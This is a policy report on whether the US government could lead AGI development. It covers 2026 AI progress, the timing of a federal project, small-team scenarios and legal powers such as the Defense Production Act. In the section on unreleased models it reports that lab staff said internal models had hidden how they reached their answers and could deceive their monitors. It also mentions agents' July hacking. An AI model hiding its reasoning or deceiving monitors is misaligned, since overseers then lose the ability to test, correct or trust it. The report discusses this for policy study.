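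These scores show that models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which critics had long said they could not do. They don't show whether a model can manage a job that lasts for months and has no clear definition of success. The scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. OpenAI had earlier raised another model's score by changing two settings, which let the model keep its previous reasoning and condense long histories. The higher score is probably the better guide to feasibility, since anyone trying to build AGI would also use the best software available.

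The results in mathematics are harder to explain away. All of these date from 2026:

- **May:** An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*
- **September 8:** OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*
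- **October 26:** OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on to show that certain problems are hard. Lance Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.
- **November:** AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers.
- **December 4:** An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

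AI systems can therefore find ideas that specialists had missed for decades. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because a computer can check a proof line by line, so thousands of agents can try ideas and discard the ones that fail. Nobody has a comparable way to check a business strategy or a diplomatic plan, and AGI would have to be good at those too. How much people contributed is also disputed in one case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI used his unpublished approach to Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies.

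The third kind of evidence bears most directly on timing, because the American labs plan to reach AGI by automating AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its human researchers worked. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

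An update on November 18, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

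If a research project needs five such tasks in a row, and agents have an independent 46 percent chance of succeeding at each, they would complete the whole chain about 2 percent of the time. A 46 percent success rate therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 46 percent of a project, and people still have to catch the failures between tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may also come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

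According to the same article, the researchers who worked on the main stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Agents looked less capable in an outside test. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August by AI as Normal Technology, a team centered at Princeton gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars in computing and model use. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them on the basis of poor data, and they left more than half of their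 model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But the failures fit OpenAI's account, in which agents do more and more of the work while people decide what is worth doing.

This evidence is far better than what Roosevelt had about the atomic bomb in 1939, though it doesn't establish that AGI will arrive by a particular date.

### How much time the government would need

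A simple model shows what the timing requires. Start the clock when evidence appears that could convince a reasonable official. The recognition lag, *R*, runs from then until the government decides to lead. The mobilization lag, *M*, runs from that decision until a government-led project is working at the frontier. Let *T* be the time from the evidence to AGI if the companies simply carry on. The government can lead only if

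*R* + *M* < *T*

Even then it might choose not to, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

For the bomb, *R* was 36 months, from the discovery of fission to the meeting of December 1941 that organized the weapons program. *M* was 43 months, from that meeting to the first test. Counting from Roosevelt's written approval a month later changes the split to 37 and 42, but the total is 79 months either way. That was soon enough because nobody else was close to a bomb. The whole construction time counts as mobilization here, even though the Army was in charge long before the test, because a new federal AGI project would be trying to catch up with companies that already had working systems. It would have to build most of what they had before it could lead.

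For AGI, it is reasonable to count from July 2026, the month of the hacking by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is 20 months later. If the government took as long to start and finish an AGI project as it did with the atomic bomb, it would finish in February 2033, almost five years after OpenAI's target.

Merging the existing companies would be much faster. Google announced in April 2023 that it was combining its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, and released its first Gemini model that December, about eight months later. Suppose that the government could merge rival companies as quickly:

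| Case | *R* | *M* | Project ready | Compared with March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb's lags | 36 months | 43 months | February 2033 | 59 months late |
| Decision in January 2027, new project at the bomb's pace | 6 months | 43 months | August 2030 | 29 months late |
| Decision in January 2027, merger | 6 months | 8 months | September 2027 | 6 months early |
| Decision in January 2028, merger | 18 months | 8 months | September 2028 | 6 months late |

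Under these assumptions, a new organization built from scratch would not be ready in time, and a merger would be only if the government decided before July 2027. Eight months is also optimistic for merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Google already owned both of the labs it merged, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have different shareholders and different software, and their staff could quit. If merging them took 14 months, the government would have to decide by January 2027.

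The weakest assumption is that AGI arrives in March 2028. OpenAI could miss its target, and an automated AI researcher would not be AGI by itself. Suppose the automated researcher arrives on time, but AGI still requires three more years of research at today's pace. If the automated researcher tripled that pace, AGI would come in March 2029, and the government would have another year. If it made no difference, AGI would come in March 2031, and even a new government project started in January 2027 could be ready in time. OpenAI expects research to speed up, but not explosively. It writes that progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck and compute will remain scarce.

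The government could also lengthen *T* by slowing the companies down while it organized. OpenAI's experience suggests that a federal order restricting one model would gain little time, and that an order restricting chips would gain more. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The next week, Astra's computing power fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analyzed, but researchers moved other experiments onto the free chips and made up about 85 percent of the drop.

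*R* is the hardest number to estimate because recognition does not happen everywhere at once. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) said that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". A year later the intelligence agencies were paying close attention, but the president was dismissing some of the warnings as a conspiracy. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, guesses that it would take another event at least as shocking as the July hacking to change Trump's mind or give Congress the votes to override him. If he is right, the recognition lag depends mostly on when the next such accident happens.

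### Starting too early, or finding the work done

Evidence could persuade the government to start a crash project too early for it to succeed, as happened with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Starting too early would be much more expensive now. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, a single sprint of three and a half years would cost around $455 billion, and the nine premature sprints that Levin and Maas imagine before a successful one would cost about $4.1 trillion. Congress would be unlikely to pay for a second attempt after one such failure, let alone a tenth. A government that started too early could therefore have no project under way when AGI became possible.

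Today's evidence could mislead officials. A president impressed by the mathematical proofs might pool the country's chips to train larger models of the current kind. If the missing ability turned out to be learning through a body in the physical world, as many Chinese scientists believe, the project would have spent its money on the wrong approach. A merger would waste less money than a new organization, because the companies would be spending most of it anyway, but it could still commit all the companies to one approach.

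If the evidence comes late, officials may not be convinced until AGI is nearly finished. They could still seize or restrict the system, but a company would have built it.

Fundraising, one of the signs that Levin and Maas proposed watching, is no longer much help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The leading companies have been raising enormous sums for years, so another huge share sale is little evidence of whether AGI is one year away or ten. Changes in how a company uses its own models would be better evidence, but outsiders see those only if the company reports them.

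Waiting for better proof makes a false start less likely but uses up the time left. Officials could make up some of that time by shortening *M*, the time a merger takes, before they commit to a project. They could draft the contracts, clear key researchers to handle secrets and prepare secure sites. If that cut *M* from 14 months to six, they could wait until September 2027 to decide, eight months longer, and still meet the March 2028 date. These preparations would be better evidence that Washington intends to lead than any speech about a new Manhattan Project.

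### What officials learn about unreleased models

Some federal officials see frontier models before the public. By May 2026 all five of the largest American developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing center early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. DiMolfetta reported in August that the National Security Agency, which takes part in the testing, wants access to "all" models, though its deputy director would not name the participating companies.

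But this view is narrow and comes late. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under an order Trump signed on June 2, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Developers may also consult officials about a model still under development. The order's classified tests measure how well a model can hack, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Hacking ability is important for security but is a poor measure of how close a company is to AGI. Thirty days' warning is also much shorter than the time a merger would take, which is at least eight months.

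A company can use a model for its own research long before it plans a release. Infobae reports that when OpenAI surveyed 28 of its researchers, 27 preferred working with its latest internal model to getting help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control internal models more powerful than any they had released. Some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers, according to International Business Times UK's summary of the report, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they saw. If they are right, the most important evidence about AGI is in systems that officials may not have tested. Tests would also be less reliable on models that can deceive their monitors.

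It is hard to tell how much the companies share beyond the minimum. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). In June, administration officials had told the Commerce Department's testers to stop publishing their assessments while agencies carried out the new order (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Academics and most members of Congress therefore know less about what the government has found than they did in the spring.

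The White House may know more, because officials have asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could shorten the recognition lag, because a worrying result would reach the president's advisers sooner. But it could also lengthen the lag if the staff felt pressure to tell those advisers what they wanted to hear.

Other information never has to reach Washington. Six companies accepted outside auditors in their September accord with Trump, but those auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Wiblin thinks Congress should make company staff answer questions under oath, including which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now and how much compute they are using. He also thinks China may be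 stealing the weights of American models, which would give Beijing fuller access to them than the US government has. He points to no confirmed theft, but the comparison is fair, since a spy with the weights could study a model for as long as he liked.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release and information about how they were trained and tested, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a special committee of both chambers of Congress to address the dangers of automated AI research.

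The most useful proposal for a government that wanted to lead may be one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials could then see research speeding up before a finished product reached their testers. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI labs to track and publish measures of research automation. Until it does, the government's best public information about how fast OpenAI is automating its research comes from the company's own blog.

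## Could a small team build AGI first?

The US government's advantages over the AI companies are its borrowing power, its legal powers and its ability to pool chips. These would matter little against a team that needed only a good idea and a few computers. Some of the people who took AGI seriously before it was respectable expected such a team to build it, and a few researchers still do.

### The case for a few people with an idea

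The argument that a small team could build AGI first depends on two claims: that AGI requires a few new insights more than a great deal of engineering, and that small groups find insights that large organizations miss.

Ben Goertzel wanted a Sputnik moment partly because he was short of money. In 2010 he estimated what it would cost his project to build an "AGI toddler", which he would then teach and improve. He asked for 33 people: about ten AI programmers, 15 people for infrastructure, robotics and virtual worlds, and a small staff for management and documentation. At roughly $130,000 per person a year, plus hardware and an office, the project would cost $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought he could do it for as little as $10 million outside the United States. He called the sum "pocket change" for many wealthy people and institutions.

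Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, pictured AGI needing even less hardware. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, he predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", in which one AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it far surpassed everyone else. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. He argued partly from biology. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), he wrote that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a very similar design, yet are "so much more powerful", so small changes in design must sometimes bring enormous gains. His own institute had once sought funds to build such a system, but in October 2013 he told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, "It doesn't, necessarily,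 have to be in MIRI's basement."

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, raised $20 million in 2022 for Keen Technologies, a startup based on a similar idea (Dallas Innovates, *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*, 2022). In early 2023 he predicted in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* that AGI would take a few tens of thousands of lines of code, "something that one person could write". (The Chrome browser has more than 20 million.) He reasoned that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information and that the brain's share is about 40 megabytes, so the instructions for an intelligent brain can't be very long. He thought the field was about half a dozen insights away from AGI.

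Carmack also thought the big labs might miss those insights because they hired from the same pool of academics. He saw "groupthink" in how OpenAI, Google and Facebook had released image generators within months of one another. A company that finds a billion-dollar product on the way to AGI will also be tempted to stop and sell it. There is broader evidence that small teams are more original. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They found that small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited instead of earlier work, while large teams tended to extend existing ideas.

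Steven Byrnes gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found, citing the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence. He says the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes expects that language models will never reach AGI, however large they get. He guesses that the right algorithm could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work.

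One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points to simple ideas that people overlooked for years, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could prove, despite a million-dollar prize, until AI helped. Byrnes expected language models to help with the search only as much as earlier research tools did, but AI's work in mathematics in 2026 suggests that he underestimated them. The people with the most capable AI models may now be the most likely to find such overlooked ideas.

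In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom left open whether a small team could build AGI first. He thought that emulating a human brain on a computer would take a large project because it requires so much equipment and so many kinds of expertise, but he found other kinds of AI harder to judge. A large project would have the advantage if the system had many parts that engineers had to tune and fill with knowledge by hand, but a small team or even one person might be able to build a simple system that depended on a few correct principles. He added that a small project was more likely to make the final breakthrough if earlier progress was public. AI companies' secrecy makes a small team's job harder now than it was in 2014.

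### Few people, little money, little compute

"Small" can mean few people, little money or little compute. Goertzel's plan was small in all three ways, but since 2010 some projects have been small in one way and not in others.

The expectation that few people would be needed has held up best. Three researchers built AlexNet, and eight, most of them at Google, wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. GPT-3's paper had 31 authors, and OpenAI credits more than 200 people with work on GPT-4. The leading developers still employ few people relative to what they earn. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earns about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, both more than any technology company on Forbes's list of the 2,000 largest public companies.

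But the groups that had the ideas often didn't benefit most from them. Google bought the AlexNet researchers' company within months, and OpenAI used Google's transformer to build ChatGPT. A small team might therefore make the last discovery needed for AGI and still not be the first to build it.

The expectation that building AGI would take little money has held up badly. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as small teams that hoped to build AGI, and they came closest to it after they had grown. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and sold itself to Google in 2014. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, then created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars, much of it for computing. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according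 to Epoch AI.

In 2017 Goertzel's project SingularityNET raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, more than the $25 million he had asked for in 2010, but no toddler-level AGI followed. This was only a partial test of his estimate, because SingularityNET was also building a marketplace for AI services.

The expectation that AGI would need little compute has held up worst. AlexNet trained on two gaming graphics cards and took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Grok 3, in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶, or 800 million times as many. Nobody relying on Yudkowsky's desktop computer as a guide would have expected such growth. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalized faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

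Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), had described the pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and each time, simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually outperformed them. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the researchers' cleverness had mattered less than they hoped. Levin and Maas cited the essay as a reason the field might already be on the runway.

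Carmack pointed out that the core code of GPT-3 was only thousands of lines long, and he described AGI as "a simple program exploited at massive scale". Sutton's lesson also explains how he could be right about the code but wrong that a small team could build AGI, since a program short enough for one person to write can still cost billions of dollars to train.

The record covers only the methods people have found, though, so it doesn't show how much compute AGI needs in principle. In a 2020 study of the brain's computing power, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. Twenty years of learning at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of what it took to train GPT-4. About 600 H100 chips could perform that many operations in a month at 40 percent utilization, which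 would cost about $1.3 million at $3 an hour per chip. The calculation leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain. Nobody has the software, but if somebody found it, a small team could afford the compute.

### Falling costs and the second team

The cost of a given AI capability has been falling 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

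The rate at which prices fall varies by task, from between 7- and 10-fold a year on games to between 16- and 19-fold on mathematics. Estimates from other studies vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on another. Some of the decline may come from companies selling below cost to win customers.

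Suppose that training the first AGI costs $10 billion and that the cost of training an equally capable system then falls 13-fold a year. After *t* years the cost is

$10 billion ÷ 13ᵗ

If a company built the first AGI for $10 billion in March 2028, and the cost of matching it fell 13-fold each year, that cost would reach $10 million in about 2.7 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 13). A team with $10 million could match it around November 2030.

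Prices also tend to fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slowed steadily over those two years and then stayed at 4.7-fold a year, the answer would still be about 2.7 years.

The 13-fold figure is the weaker part of the example because it measures the cost of running a model, and training costs seem to have fallen more slowly. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Chips also deliver about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so the cost of training to that level would fall about 3.7-fold a year.

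V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, provides a rough check. DeepSeek put the chip rental for its final training run at $5.6 million. Altman had said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million, and V3 was generally the better model. The cost therefore fell at least 18-fold in 21 months, or about fivefold a year. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's figure leaves out its research and failed experiments, but the annual rate is much closer to 3.7 than to 13.

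| Team's training budget | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 3.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 11 months | 21 months |
| $100 million | 22 months | 42 months |
| $10 million | 32 months | 64 months |

Every delay in the table is counted from when somebody else has already spent $10 billion. Cheaper training therefore helps small teams follow but does little to help them be first. The leading company benefits from the same improvements. If costs did fall 13-fold a year, by the time the $10 million team had built AGI, another $10 billion would buy the leader a thousand times as much as the first $10 billion did. Tabarrok (2026) argues similarly in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that freely downloadable models threaten frontier developers less than they appear to, because the developers' own models are also getting cheaper to run.

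In 2025, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. Large companies trained many of those models, so the short lag is better evidence of what a small team can use than of what it can build.

A small team could build AGI first if it found a much cheaper method before anyone had built AGI the expensive way. To be first with $10 million, it would need a method about a thousand times cheaper than the leader's. It would also have to keep the method secret until it had finished, because a company that copied the idea could run it with far more compute. Byrnes expects a saving of about that size, with AGI needing a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022, but nobody has demonstrated it.

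### Agents instead of staff

Goertzel wanted 33 people because his plan involved that much work. In 2026, AI agents made it much easier to do such work without so many people. The clearest example involves Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Mathematicians then wanted a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community effort to produce one, which he expected to take years.

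In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had done the job in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them, and his mathematical input was occasional instructions like "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The agents produced about six billion tokens, or word fragments. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculated that this many tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, compared with the £1 million grant for Buzzard's five-year effort.

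In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, and no researcher steered them. One agent assigned work to the other 999, which shared notes through a database.

People had still done a good deal of work beforehand. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, the first run went badly, and the agents kept losing track of what they had finished, until they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and three other researchers built for dividing up proofs. For the second run, Martin and colleagues supplied a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first run. Wiles had also shown that the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it.

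Nobody could give agents such a list for AGI. The Fermat project had a huge number of parts to work on, whereas the small-team argument assumes that AGI depends on a single insight. Agents are most useful on work that money could already speed up, so they help a company with a data center at least as much as they help a small team.

They might still help a small team look for the insight. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Over two sessions, the model found a new lower bound related to the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. It wrote 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the price The Next Web used.

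But Sumner worked for Anthropic and had a model the public couldn't use. A small team elsewhere would have to rent weaker agents from the companies it hoped to beat, or run open models that are some months behind. Replacing employees with agents also means paying for compute instead of salaries. A team with few people can still need a lot of compute, and the leading developers have the most.

### Small companies with large budgets

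Some new AI companies have few employees and a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September, and it raised another $2 billion in 2025. As planned, it had released no product by late 2025, because Sutskever wanted to work on superintelligence without commercial distractions. Around the same time, Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, left Meta to start a company that builds models of how the physical world behaves.

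Sutskever made the best argument for such companies in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, when ideas would be scarcer than chips. He pointed out that the transformer paper's experiments used no more than 64 graphics cards. Large companies also use much of their computing to serve customers, so their lead in research computing is smaller than their lead in total computing. This argument applies to discovering an idea, but Sutskever accepted that a company might need much more computing to build the most powerful system with it. His company's $3 billion would pay for about three weeks of OpenAI's planned computing in 2026.

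Carmack's company is smaller, and its public results are modest. Sutton joined him in 2023, and the two aimed to build a prototype with signs of general intelligence by 2030, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. Sutton has since argued that systems that learn from their own experience will replace language models, which learn from human writing. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot Carmack presented that year, which used a camera and a mechanical joystick to play a real Atari console. He built it because he thinks researchers rely too much on simulations that wait for the program to act. This is serious research on a neglected problem, but it is a long way from AGI. Carmack told his investors only that he had a "non-negligible chance" of finding some of the important pieces.

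A team with little compute could build the first AGI only if current methods fell short or took longer than expected, a method that needs less compute existed, and a small team found and used it before a large company did. If each condition had even odds, given the ones before it, the chance would be 1 in 8. The progress of 2026 makes it seem less than 50% likely that current methods will stall for long, and the large companies can now use thousands of agents to search for new ones. So the chance is probably below 1 in 8, although anyone who shares Byrnes's view of the brain would put it much higher.

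### What a small team's success would mean for Washington

If a small team built AGI first with little compute, the government would almost certainly not have led. Officials might learn about the project only after it had worked. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they believed was close to superintelligence, but he noted that AI would be harder to monitor than brain emulation, since people could do some of the work on a personal computer or with pen and paper. He thought intelligence agencies could still identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI. But the agencies would have to guess which of those people had the right approach, and until the system worked, even the field's leading experts might well guess wrong.

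Byrnes is more pessimistic and expects that, once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing the location of every large data center would then help a government only slightly.

Officials would have more room to intervene if a small team needed many chips, because it would have to rent them from a company like Google or Amazon, which the government could find and pressure. A few dozen researchers would also be easier to bring into a federal project than the thousands who work at OpenAI, and they might welcome the compute it offered. But a large company could make them an offer within weeks, as Google did with AlexNet's creators, while the government was still deciding who should approach them.

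Even if the government built the first AGI, others could weaken its position by building their own. At the rates in the table, a team with $10 million could train an equivalent system within about three to five years if it learned the methods. To control who can use AGI after that, the government would need to keep the methods secret or restrict access to chips, and it would have to do so for everyone, not only the few companies at the frontier.

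## What powers could the government use to take control?

Officials would need legal authority to keep AI methods secret, ration chips or take over a company. American law gives the president a good deal of power over what companies sell and to whom, but much less over who owns and runs them. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes with steel, uranium or spare parts in mind, so it is often unclear how a court would apply them to an AI model.

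### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report on a bill to update the law, explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president offer companies money to expand production. The Act's definition of national defense includes energy and critical infrastructure, and the president can use these powers without declaring an emergency.

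An agency uses the priority power by putting a rating on an order. A supplier must fill DO-rated orders before unrated ones, and DX-rated orders before both. In 2007, the Pentagon gave the DX rating to armored trucks that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq. In 2024, the US-China Commission wanted the same rating for AI supplies. That rating would put a federal project ahead of Meta in line for Nvidia's chips, but it would not give officials control of Nvidia.

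The Commerce Department's rules let suppliers reject some rated orders. A company may refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if it doesn't supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any for two years. A frontier developer might use the last exception to keep an unreleased research model, though officials could argue that it regularly sells similar models. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the government could use it to order a model from OpenAI but not to order OpenAI's researchers to build it.

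A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a trillion-dollar company, but its chief executive would care about the prison term. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

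The original Act also let the president requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The rest of the Act needs regular renewal, and it appears to be in force only until December 11, 2026. It lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap law that extends various expiring authorities to December 11 (Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). The Act is probably among them, because Trump invoked its financing powers on October 22 to support oil production (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

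If Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse again, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. They could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, including one that lets competitors cooperate under a government-approved agreement with some protection from antitrust law. That could be useful if the frontier developers agreed to combine their work.

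### Could control of compute amount to a ban?

Priority orders alone would probably not produce the de facto ban Hastings-Woodhouse describes, in which a federal project takes so many chips that nobody else can train a frontier model. Even a project as large as the one Berg and Ho imagined would leave roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in private hands, enough for almost a dozen clusters the size of Colossus 2. To create such a ban, officials would also have to control how the owners used those chips.

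Title I's power to allocate materials, services and facilities comes closer to what officials would need. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can make a company reserve capacity for defense work, forbid a particular action, or limit how much of something anyone may put to a given use. An order that set a low cap on the chips available for private frontier training would effectively ban that training.

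To control the general distribution of a material in this way, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that meeting defense needs by other means would seriously disrupt the civilian market. Scarcity would have been easy to show in 2026, when AI chip rental prices were rising. The finding about market disruption would be awkward, because the order itself would disrupt the country's largest investment boom.

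Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the early Cold War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country, a much smaller step than shutting down an industry's main activity. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of vast economic importance, and a halt to private frontier training would surely count as one. But judges tend to defer to presidents on national security, so a temporary order after a major attack would have a much better chance of surviving in court than a permanent one in peacetime, which would probably be struck down.

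### Keeping the methods secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order private inventors to keep their inventions secret. If a defense agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. Several thousand orders are in effect. An inventor who breaks one can go to prison for up to two years, and owners can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

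The Act applies only when somebody files for a patent. Frontier developers keep many of their best methods as trade secrets, so the Patent Office may never see the ones that matter most. A secrecy order also requires the owner to keep the invention secret, but not to hand it over.

Ordinary classification doesn't cover much more. Under the executive order that governs it, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that invents a training method with its own money can usually discuss it with anyone, unless it has signed a contract that forbids this.

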